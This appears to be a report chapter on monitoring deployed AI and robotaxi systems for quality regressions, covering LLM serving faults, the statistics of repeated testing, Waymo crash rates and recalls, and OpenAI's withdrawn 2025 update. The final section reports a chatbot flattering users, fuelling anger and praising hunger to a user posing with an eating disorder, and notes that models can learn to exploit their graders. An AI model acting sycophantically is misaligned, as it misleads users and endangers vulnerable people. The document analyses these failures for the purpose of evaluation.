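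An outage is much easier to detect than a drop in quality. On 16 June 2026, about 10% of requests to Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models began to return errors at 17:23 UTC, and the company was investigating by 17:29 (Anthropic, *Elevated errors across many models*, 2026). Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, found that automatic monitoring had detected about 74% of 156 severe incidents in Microsoft's model services. About 60% of the incidents were failures of the software that runs the model, often timeouts. A computer can count timeouts, but it can't detect a wrong answer this way if the answer arrives on time.

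Engineers call these faults silent errors. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 70 resolved cases in vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source programs for running language models. One fault cut the score of Google's Gemma 3 model on a benchmark by nearly 30%, and developers spent months on wrong diagnoses. Accumulated rounding error alone, with no programming mistake, caused about a fifth of the cases.

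Gu and colleagues' tool sends the same prompts through the fast software and a slower, trusted version. It compares the intermediate results component by component to find the first difference too large for rounding to explain. On a set of real errors, it found the cause on the first attempt 80% of the time, at an average cost of about $30 per case. But someone has to suspect a fault before running the tool, and it needs access to the serving software, which customers of commercial providers do not have.

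### How many questions a repeated test needs

The noise that Anthropic blamed can be calculated. Suppose a provider tests the service before and after a change, using a new random sample of questions each time, and wants to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 88%. The number of questions needed in each run is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.1056) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 3,800

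Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives a power of 80%, where power is the chance of detecting a real fall. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the general formula, of which this is a simple case. With 500 questions per run, the power is only about 17%, so the provider would miss the fall about five times out of six. A test of that size reliably detects only falls of about 6 points or more.

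Asking the same questions both times is more efficient, provided the evaluator compares the results question by question. Suppose 1,000 questions produce these results:

| | Correct after the change | Wrong after the change |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct before** | 865 | 35 |
| **Wrong before** | 15 | 85 |

Accuracy has fallen from 90% to 88%. Only the 50 questions whose result changed carry information about the fall. If the service were as good as before, each of them would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, and at least 35 of the 50 would go from correct to wrong only about 0.3% of the time. An evaluator who instead treated the two runs as separate samples might dismiss the fall, because chance alone would produce one at least this large about 8% of the time.

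This is a version of McNemar's test, which dates from 1947. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, applied it to models that engineers had altered to run faster or more cheaply, and found that it could detect accuracy drops as small as 0.3%. Detecting the fall from 90% to 88% with 80% power takes about 980 questions if 5% of results change between runs, as in the example, and about 1,960 if 10% change.

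Kübler and colleagues also advise leaving out questions whose results are unlikely to change. They cut one benchmark almost in half this way and kept most of the informative questions. The shortened set is good for detecting a decline, but it no longer measures the model's accuracy on ordinary questions.

Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent questions. Miller found that, on a benchmark with many questions about each text, the correct margin of error was about three times the one calculated as if all the questions were independent. An evaluator would need roughly nine times as many questions, spread over more texts, to reach the precision expected from independent questions.

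### How a small fault hides in an average

Even 3,800 questions would probably not have exposed the routing fault in its first weeks. Anthropic has not published how much worse the answers from the wrong servers were, so suppose that accuracy was 90% on the right servers and 50% on the wrong ones. The last column below gives the number of questions per run needed to detect the fall from 90%, again with new questions in each run.

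| Share of requests on the wrong servers | Average accuracy | Questions per run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 89.7% | About 140,000 |
| 16% | 83.6% | About 440 |
| 100% | 50% | About 20 |

The last row shows what a provider would see if it tested the wrong servers separately. Twenty questions to each group of servers could reveal a fault that takes 140,000 questions to detect in the overall average. Providers can break down their results by server, chip and platform, but customers usually cannot see which server answered them.

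The calculation assumes that test questions reach the servers the same way customers' requests do. If the provider tests a separate copy of the model, no number of questions will reveal a routing error. With sticky routing, a test that sends all its questions in one session may also miss the error, because it may reach only healthy servers.

For some faults, counting a symptom works better than measuring accuracy. Thai characters should almost never appear in an answer to an ordinary English question, so even a few are suspicious. If a fault put them in one answer in 1,000, a scan of 3,000 answers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. After the second fault, Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. Such a check is easy to run but finds only symptoms that someone has thought to look for.

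### The Claude Code faults of 2026

In the 2025 postmortem, Anthropic also said it had developed evaluations that could better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and that it would run quality tests continuously on the live service. It planned to build tools for investigating users' reports while protecting their privacy.

In March 2026, users again complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, attributed this to three changes in Claude Code and two related products:

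- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to make answers faster. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a change that was meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The fix came on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told the model to write no more than 25 words between actions and, usually, no more than 100 in a final answer. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

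The safeguards promised in 2025 did not catch these faults before release, and Anthropic said users' reports allowed it to identify and fix them. At first, neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems. One reason is that these faults were in the product built around the model, not in the servers as in 2025. The API worked normally throughout, so a test that sent questions to the model through the API would not have revealed them.

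Each change got past the tests for a different reason. Anthropic's evaluations had shown that medium reasoning was slightly less capable, but the company misjudged what users wanted and accepted the loss in exchange for speed. The deletion bug passed code reviews and automated tests, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments then made it harder to reproduce. The word limit passed several weeks of testing. Engineers later removed instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

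Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions. It also promised longer trials and gradual releases for changes that might reduce quality, and said more employees would use the public version. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticized the company for taking seven weeks to explain the decline and argued that developers need information while a problem is ongoing. Anthropic does not appear to have published another postmortem on quality by early December 2026, so there is little public evidence on whether the newer controls work.

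### Watching a live service

The most direct way to watch a service is to rerun a fixed set of questions through the same product and settings that customers use. Cost limits how often a firm can do this. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that asking a model 100 algebra questions every hour would cost $332 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. An earlier public project that tested five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. These sums are small for a company with one important product, but they add up for anyone watching hundreds of services.

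Their alternative costs about 14 cents a year per model. It sends the single letter "x" every hour, requests one token (a word or part of a word) in reply, and records the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly, so a statistical test compares each day's averages with the next day's. Chauvin and colleagues followed 189 endpoints, each of which is one model offered by one provider, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Almost all the changes affected models whose weights are public, which users might expect to be more stable. Two providers replied to questions about earlier suspected changes but would not share details, and two others did not answer.

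The method can show that something has changed, but not whether the answers are better or worse, so it is best used to trigger a fuller test. It also works only where the provider reveals the probabilities. On one large marketplace, 23% of the reachable endpoints did so.

A provider can also release a change to a small share of users first and compare their results with everyone else's, which engineers call a canary release. Here too, small faults take many answers to detect. If users give a thumbs-down to 1% of answers and the new version raises this to 1.2%, detecting the difference takes about 43,000 answers from each version. If the service gives a million answers a day and 1% come from the new version, collecting enough of them takes more than four days. A canary release also protects only against changes that someone treats as risky, and the change that spread the routing fault was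 routine.

Customers can often pin a model version by asking the provider for a dated snapshot instead of the latest model. They can then test a new version before switching. Chishti (2026) proposes in *Test Before You Deploy* that customers write down how the model may behave, test each kind of risk separately and block any update that fails. In an exploratory trial on several model versions, tests aimed at specific risks found declines that did not show in overall scores. But Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2023 that OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months, so pinning could only delay a switch. Pinning also fixes only the model and would not have protected customers from Anthropic's server faults. Providers usually present endpoints like those that Chauvin and colleagues tracked as fixed versions, so customers may not be able to rely on that description.

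User complaints cover situations that no test designer thought of, and they revealed the problems at Anthropic in both years. But they are slow and hard to interpret. Complaints can rise without any change in the model, because people who use a chatbot more notice more of its limitations. Narayanan and Kapoor reported this as a common explanation for the belief in 2023 that GPT-4 was getting worse. An engineer can also learn little from a complaint such as "Claude seems worse today" without seeing the conversation behind it.

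Privacy rules often prevent engineers from reading that conversation. Anthropic limits how and when engineers can see users' exchanges, particularly those not submitted as feedback. This protects people who discuss their health or their employer's code, but it slowed the search for the 2025 faults. The company asks users to report bad answers through a command or a thumbs-down button, so what engineers see depends on which users report. Engineers can write artificial conversations and study those freely, but they can easily leave out a case such as a session that someone resumes after lunch.

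## Robotaxi crash rates and the school bus fault

Car crashes usually leave a record, while wrong answers from a chatbot often don't. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, knows how many miles its cars have driven with nobody at the wheel, and a federal order requires it to report its crashes. Police records show how often human drivers crash in the same cities. Robotaxi safety can therefore be measured in crashes per mile and compared with human driving, but chatbot safety has no such unit or baseline. By mid-2026, Waymo's crash rates were far below those of human drivers. Over the previous year, however, its cars had repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped for children, even after Waymo updated the software to prevent it.

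### Crashes per driverless mile

Waymo publishes its crash rates online and updates them on the same schedule as its reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It counts crashes in which another vehicle, a person or an object touched a driverless Waymo car, regardless of fault. This includes crashes in which the Waymo car had stopped in the road, but not those in which it was parked in a valid space.

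| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Fewer crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 55 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 357 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 841 | 82% |

Waymo publishes the last two columns, and the other two are calculated from them. For example, if 55 fewer serious crashes is a 94.8% reduction, human drivers would have had 55 ÷ 0.948, or about 58. A crash counts as serious if the police report lists anyone, inside or outside the Waymo, as incapacitated or killed.

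To estimate the human figures, Waymo starts with state records of police-reported crashes and of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road its taxis use, and leaves out freeways. It then adjusts for where in each city its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and drive a quarter of their miles downtown, so their citywide average is 3. If Waymo drives three-quarters of its miles downtown, the fair comparison is a human rate of 5. A Waymo rate of 4 would then be better than the adjusted human rate, although it is worse than the citywide average.

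The human rate must also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Waymo's mileage covers only its own cars, so its crash rate should be compared with the rate per driver. US police reports list an average of 1.8 vehicles per crash, so counting crashes would make Waymo look almost twice as bad relative to human drivers.

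NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes between human drivers, whereas Waymo has to report every alleged injury. To correct for this, Waymo divides the human injury rate by 0.68. Without the correction, the expected number of injury crashes would be about 696 instead of 1,024, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the other two rates, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

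### What three serious crashes can show

The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on only three events, so chance matters. When events are rare and independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each count for a given long-run average. The 95% interval for Waymo's average runs from 0.62, where three or more crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time, to 8.77, where three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. These are 1% and 15% of the 58 crashes expected under the human benchmark, so Waymo's true reduction is probably between 85% and 99% if that benchmark is right.

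Results for single cities are much less certain. The expected numbers in the table below come from Waymo's published rates, and the intervals use the same method.

| City | Miles (millions) | Expected serious crashes | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9.5 | 1 | 90% | 41% to nearly 100% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 32.6 | 2 | 94% | 78% to 99% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0 | 100% | 63% to 100% |
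| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 100% | About 0% to 100% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | 100% | 94% more crashes to 100% fewer |

The 100% figure for Atlanta is weak evidence. If Waymo crashed there as often as human drivers, it would still have about a 15% chance of having no serious crash. San Francisco accounts for more than half of the expected serious crashes, because the human rate there is almost four times as high as in Phoenix. The overall result therefore depends heavily on whether the San Francisco benchmark is accurate.

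The interval of 85% to 99% accounts for chance variation in Waymo's crash count but not for errors in the benchmark. If human drivers' true rate were half the benchmark, they would have had 29 serious crashes, and the reduction would be 90%, with an interval of 70% to 98%. Waymo's results would be compatible with no improvement only if the benchmark were more than six times too high. The count of three serious crashes could also be too low, because Waymo leaves a case out of the serious category if it cannot get the police report in time. Two more serious crashes would lower the reduction to 91%.

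### Why deaths are still too rare to compare

Waymo includes deaths in all three categories but doesn't compare deaths separately, because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At two fatal crashes per 100 million miles, roughly the US average, human-driven vehicles would be involved in 5.4 fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The table shows what Waymo could conclude from different numbers of fatal crashes.

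| Fatal crashes | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% fewer | 32% to 100% fewer |
| 1 | 82% fewer | 3% more to nearly 100% fewer |
| 2 | 63% fewer | 33% more to 96% fewer |
| 3 | 45% fewer | 62% more to 89% fewer |

A single crash changes the estimate by 18 percentage points, enough to make the result statistically insignificant. If robotaxis prevented 80% of fatal crashes, Waymo would need to drive about 400 million miles to have an 80% chance of showing it. If they prevented half, it would need more than a billion.

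Simulation can provide evidence sooner. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver in each with its own software. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that robotaxis would prevent many of the deaths that human drivers cause. But the simulation included only crashes between human drivers, so it cannot reveal new kinds of crash that robotaxis might cause.

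### Objections to the benchmark

The average crash rate for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Waymo says its comparison measures the effect of replacing the driving that happens now. Nobody records how many miles sober drivers cover, so their crash rate is hard to calculate. Before release, Waymo also compares how well its software and a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver avoid collisions.

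A related objection is that robotaxis are newer than most cars and have better safety equipment. The insurer Swiss Re examined this with Waymo. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference.

Robotaxis often drive empty, which could lower their rate of injury crashes without preventing any crashes. Waymo points out that it also counts injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes, so empty cars probably account for little of the reduction.

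Waymo's answer about extra traffic is less convincing. Some people worry that cheap robotaxi rides will increase total miles driven, and Waymo says total mileage would have to rise by over 80% before crashes increased. The effect on crashes depends on which trips the robotaxis replace. At Waymo's current rate, five robotaxi miles cause fewer injury crashes than one mile with a human driver, but a robotaxi ride that replaces a train journey adds some risk even if total mileage hardly changes.

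Waymo's cities have little snow, so its results are weak evidence about winter driving elsewhere. The human mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust the comparison for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. This could favour either Waymo or human drivers, depending on how much of Waymo's driving happens at night.

The reduction also varied widely by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than expected, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which made up 88 of its 183 injury crashes. These counts include cases in which a human driver hit a robotaxi that had stopped unexpectedly, so they don't show which driver was responsible.

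For repeated testing, the biggest weakness is that Waymo combines results from all its software versions. If the injury crash rate had doubled over the latest tenth of its miles, the cumulative reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 80%. Waymo replies that smaller samples have less statistical power and that it tests every new version before release. The first point is true of serious crashes but less so of injury crashes. Waymo would expect about 18 injury crashes in 26 million miles, and an increase to 35 would be easy to detect. In October 2025 its cars drove about two million miles a week, so it could have checked for such an increase every quarter.

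There is little independent evidence. Waymo's researchers developed the method in peer-reviewed papers, and the company publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculations. In March 2025, the technology site Ars Technica read through Waymo's crash reports and found that human drivers had caused the vast majority of the crashes, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. This finding supports Waymo's claims about fault but does not test the human benchmark.

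### Crash reports as evidence of safety

Firms submit crash reports so that regulators can spot problems, and using them to show that one driver is safer than another is a different purpose. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, a paper from September, argue that data collected for compliance may not support such comparisons. They describe four ways in which a comparison can go wrong:

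- The recorded event may not represent the ability in question. Few crashes, for example, do not prove that a car obeys traffic law.
- The data may lack a measure of exposure. A fleet that drives ten times as far will report more crashes even if it is safer per mile.
- Conditions may differ. A low crash rate on sunny city streets doesn't establish safety on icy rural roads.
- The way events are recorded may differ. A car full of sensors registers minor contacts that a human driver would never report.

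Companies testing driverless cars in California reported how often the automated system stopped driving or a test driver took over. Each company chose its own routes and test conditions, so one that tested on difficult streets could look worse than one that stayed on easy ones. The state's motor vehicle department warned that it had not designed these disengagement reports for comparing companies.

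Lin and colleagues consider mileage-adjusted studies, such as Waymo's, stronger evidence than raw incident counts. They also note that Waymo has the detailed mileage data a good comparison needs but is not independent, because it has an interest in the result. To address this, they propose an "evaluation contract" in which evaluators would specify the ability, outcome, exposure, conditions, data source and comparison group before interpreting the data. The paper contains no new measurements and doesn't show that Waymo's figures are wrong. Its distinctions are useful for the school bus incidents, where both the regulator and the company cited numbers without a measure of exposure.

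### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a stop sign that folds out from the side, is extended, and they must stay stopped. Waymo's cars sometimes stopped but then drove on too soon. Waymo described the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that manufacturers file with the regulator, NHTSA, when they recall vehicles. Waymo's cars are designed to avoid blocking vehicles that have priority, such as school buses. On 20 August 2025, the company released software with a new method for predicting what other road users will do, and by mid-September most of the fleet had it. With the new method, the software sometimes predicted that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, so the car drove on.

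The feature that made cars move out of the way had not caused this problem before. The fault appeared only when the cars combined that feature with the new predictions, much as Anthropic's removal of an old workaround exposed another bug in Claude. A test of the new prediction method alone could have missed the fault.

In the first known case, on 22 September, a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued while the stop arm was still out. Video taken in Atlanta the same day showed a robotaxi going around a bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report about the Atlanta incident. It reasoned that there had probably been other cases, since Waymo's robotaxis were driving about two million miles a week.

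Waymo's engineers noticed in October that its cars were passing stopped buses more often, and they found the cause. On 30 October the company decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule. It updated the fleet gradually between 5 and 17 November, after validation that it called successful but did not describe in the recall report.

The Austin school district soon had reason to doubt it. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the district's lawyer wrote that five violations came after Waymo's 5 November letter about software updates. The update took until 17 November, so some of those cars may not yet have had the new software. That delay cannot explain another violation on 1 December, which the district reported, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*.

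By 24 November the district had documented 19 violations since the start of the school year. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo that day whether it had fixed the problem and planned a recall. Waymo said the update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling stopped buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It owned every car and had already installed the update, whereas the owner of a recalled car usually has to take it to a garage. The company reported 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November and no collisions.

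### A violation with a different cause

A case from January 2026 shows how the same dangerous behaviour can continue after a company fixes one cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January an empty Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus on the other side of the road. The car then sent a question to one of Waymo's remote assistants, who help when the software is unsure: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

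In this case, the software had stopped the car and requested help, and a remote assistant gave the wrong answer. A regression test for the previous autumn's fault could have passed, because the decision about blocking the bus seems to have played no part. To find the January failure, Waymo would have needed to test the car and the remote assistant together. Testing whether the car stays stopped until the bus retracts its arm covers both causes.

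Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus in that incident had human drivers. A fair comparison between robotaxis and human drivers would require data on how often each group passes the stopped buses it encounters, which a single incident cannot provide.

### The regulator's query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency found that most of the school bus incidents identified in its earlier investigation had happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo completed the fix. The query will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report. In one Austin case, a robotaxi stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing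 the street.

The finding proves that the fix did not end the violations, but the fix may still have made them less frequent, because the period after it was much longer than the period before. NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, but suppose it identified 20 in the nine weeks before 17 November and 30 in the 35 school weeks after. Then 60% of the incidents would have come after the fix, even though the weekly number would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.9. Waymo also had more cars by then, so the number per mile would have fallen further. Greater public attention may also have led schools to report more of the later cases.

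Waymo replied that it has made significant improvements and has "received no citations since March", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, specifies that the company meant school bus citations. If true, the claim is informative, because Waymo received 12 citations in about seven weeks in autumn 2025. At that rate, it would have received about 34 in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November 2026, and receiving none would be very unlikely.

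But citations miss some violations, because someone has to notice the car, identify it and issue a ticket, and the first known incident did not lead to one. Waymo's cars have sensors that could record every stopped school bus they meet, so the company could publish the share of buses its cars pass illegally. If the old failure rate was 2%, about 150 encounters without a violation would rule out that rate at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 such encounters. The sample would need to include wide roads, buses on the opposite side and cases in which a remote assistant intervenes.

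### How the average and the fault can both be real

Waymo's crash rates count collisions, and none of the incidents in the school bus recall involved one. Illegally passing a stopped bus therefore doesn't affect the published reductions unless the car hits someone. The injury rate does include crashes like the one in January 2026, when a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica and, according to NHTSA, the company reported minor injuries.

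Even a collision would hardly have changed the average. If one of the cars had seriously injured a child, Waymo would have had four serious crashes instead of three, and the reduction would have been 93% instead of 95%. The result would still have looked excellent, even though a known fault had caused the crash.

The choice of denominator also matters. The 12 citations in autumn 2025 amounted to about one per 1.2 million miles. If the fleet had met 2,000 stopped school buses over the same 14 million miles and passed 40 of them, it would have committed one violation per 350,000 miles, which sounds rare, but also one for every 50 buses. The per-mile rate is useful for estimating the risk of an average taxi ride, while the per-bus rate is more useful to a school because it describes the situation in which children are in danger.

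A driver who ignores a stop arm endangers the children at that stop, but when Waymo releases a faulty software version, every car running it may make the same mistake in the same situation. The mistake can then recur across several cities within days. A good fix can also spread quickly, reaching the whole fleet in less than two weeks.

When he announced the recall, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company's cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. He added that high standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better", according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*. The two statements are consistent because the crash average supports the claim that Waymo's service reduces injuries overall but provides almost no information about how the cars behave around school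 buses.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had a similar problem with freeway construction zones. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its service identified and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that this time the software had failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

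Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. Between 16 and 29 June, it installed new software that was better at identifying construction zones and slowed cars that might be in one. The company also made it easier for remote assistants to help. It began returning to freeways on 25 June.

Eight more incidents occurred in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), none involved a collision or an injury. In another case, a Waymo tried to overtake police officers who were deliberately slowing traffic. California's motor vehicle department banned Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company then stopped using freeways nationwide.

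Later in November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering its entire driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The first concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo filed the second because cars had failed to stay stopped for hand signals from police officers or city workers directing traffic at intersections. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, argues that such situations are hard for robotaxis because drivers have to interpret what other people want as well as follow fixed rules. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, Waymo was still developing a remedy for the closed-lane fault, while one report said it had already installed an update for the hand-signal fault.

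Waymo's published comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so it would not have included a crash in a closed freeway lane. In the meantime, keeping the cars off freeways costs Waymo business, but it prevents the fault whatever the cause, and the company can use the cars' locations to verify that they are staying off freeways.

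## A chatbot update that passed its tests and was withdrawn

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests, including one that measured whether users liked it, but the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and for more dangerous failures, such as bad answers to people thinking about suicide.

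### What changed in training

The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first fine-tunes such a model on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to prompts, several reward signals rate the responses, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour), and whether users like it.

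The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, when a user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw, the model can give an honest reply or a flattering one.

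| | Main signal | User approval | Total if approval counts for 20% | Total if approval counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reply | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Flattering reply | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Raising approval from the lower weight to the higher one switches training from favouring the honest reply to favouring the flattering one, even if no one intends to reward flattery. With these numbers, the switch happens when approval counts for about 43% of the total.

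Besides complimenting users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT replied with slogans praising hunger.

### The tests it passed

OpenAI checked the update in four ways before release:

- Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, covered maths, coding, chat quality and personality. The results generally looked good.
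- Safety evaluations could block a release, but they dealt mostly with malicious users. They also included questions on topics such as suicide and health.
- In an A/B test, a small share of users received the new model. OpenAI looked at their ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how they used the product, and they seemed to like the model.
- Expert testers talked to the model at length. Some thought it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy.

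None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance, but had not made this work part of the release process. The testers' unease was therefore the only evidence against the update. OpenAI released it because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

### User approval as a reward and as a metric

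The A/B test could not have exposed the fault, because it rewarded user approval, as the new training signal did. If 50% of users approve of the honest reply in the example and 90% approve of the flattering one, the test records the fault as an improvement of 40 percentage points. More extreme flattery would score even higher, at least until users tired of it. A bigger test would have reduced noise, which was part of Anthropic's problem in 2025, but the result would have been just as misleading.

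In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter account, OpenAI said the problem arose because it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with users who enjoy praise at first and later find it hollow, but it may not help someone who is becoming dependent on the chatbot, because that person could stay satisfied for months.

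User ratings are still useful for other purposes. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and ratings can show whether a safety feature has made ordinary conversations worse. In May 2026 OpenAI reported on safety summaries, which carry warning signs from one conversation into another. Users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with and without them. This is reasonable evidence that the summaries did little harm to ordinary chats, but it does not show that they protected anyone.

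Evaluators can test for sycophancy without asking whether users are pleased. For example, they can describe the same quarrel to the model twice, once from each person's side. If the model sides with the speaker both times, it is sycophantic, regardless of who is right.

OpenAI used graded conversations to test GPT-5, released in August 2025, for sycophancy. The GPT-5 system card, the safety report published with the model, gives the main version a score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers became 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying users. However, OpenAI had also used sycophancy scores as a reward signal in training GPT-5. If similar graders are used for both training and testing, a model can learn what the graders overlook, much as GPT-4o learned what users enjoy. An independent check needs a different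 judge, such as people who took no part in the training.

### The withdrawal and the new release rules

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, after two days of watching early use and feedback, staff knew the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed its standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, far less than the longest of Anthropic's server faults, probably because the flattery affected everyone who used the model rather than a small share of requests.

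OpenAI then announced several changes to its release process:

- Problems with behaviour, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, can block a launch. Testers' impressions or indirect measurements can be enough, even if A/B results look good.
- Sycophancy evaluations become part of the release process.
- Some updates go first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
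- Offline evaluations and A/B tests become broader, with better tests of whether models follow the Model Spec.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

The first change matters most because it would have let the testers' doubts stop the April update. But it sets no threshold, so managers still have to decide how serious a doubt must be to outweigh good figures.

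### Conversations about psychosis, suicide and dependence

OpenAI also admitted that it had paid too little attention to how many people ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, describes the company's work on conversations that show signs of psychosis or mania, concern suicide or self-harm, or suggest unhealthy emotional reliance on the chatbot.

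For each kind, the company wrote a detailed guide to desired and undesired responses. The model should not, for example, affirm a delusion or present itself as a replacement for friends. Any response that does not fully follow the guide counts as unwanted, so the category includes minor lapses as well as dangerous advice.

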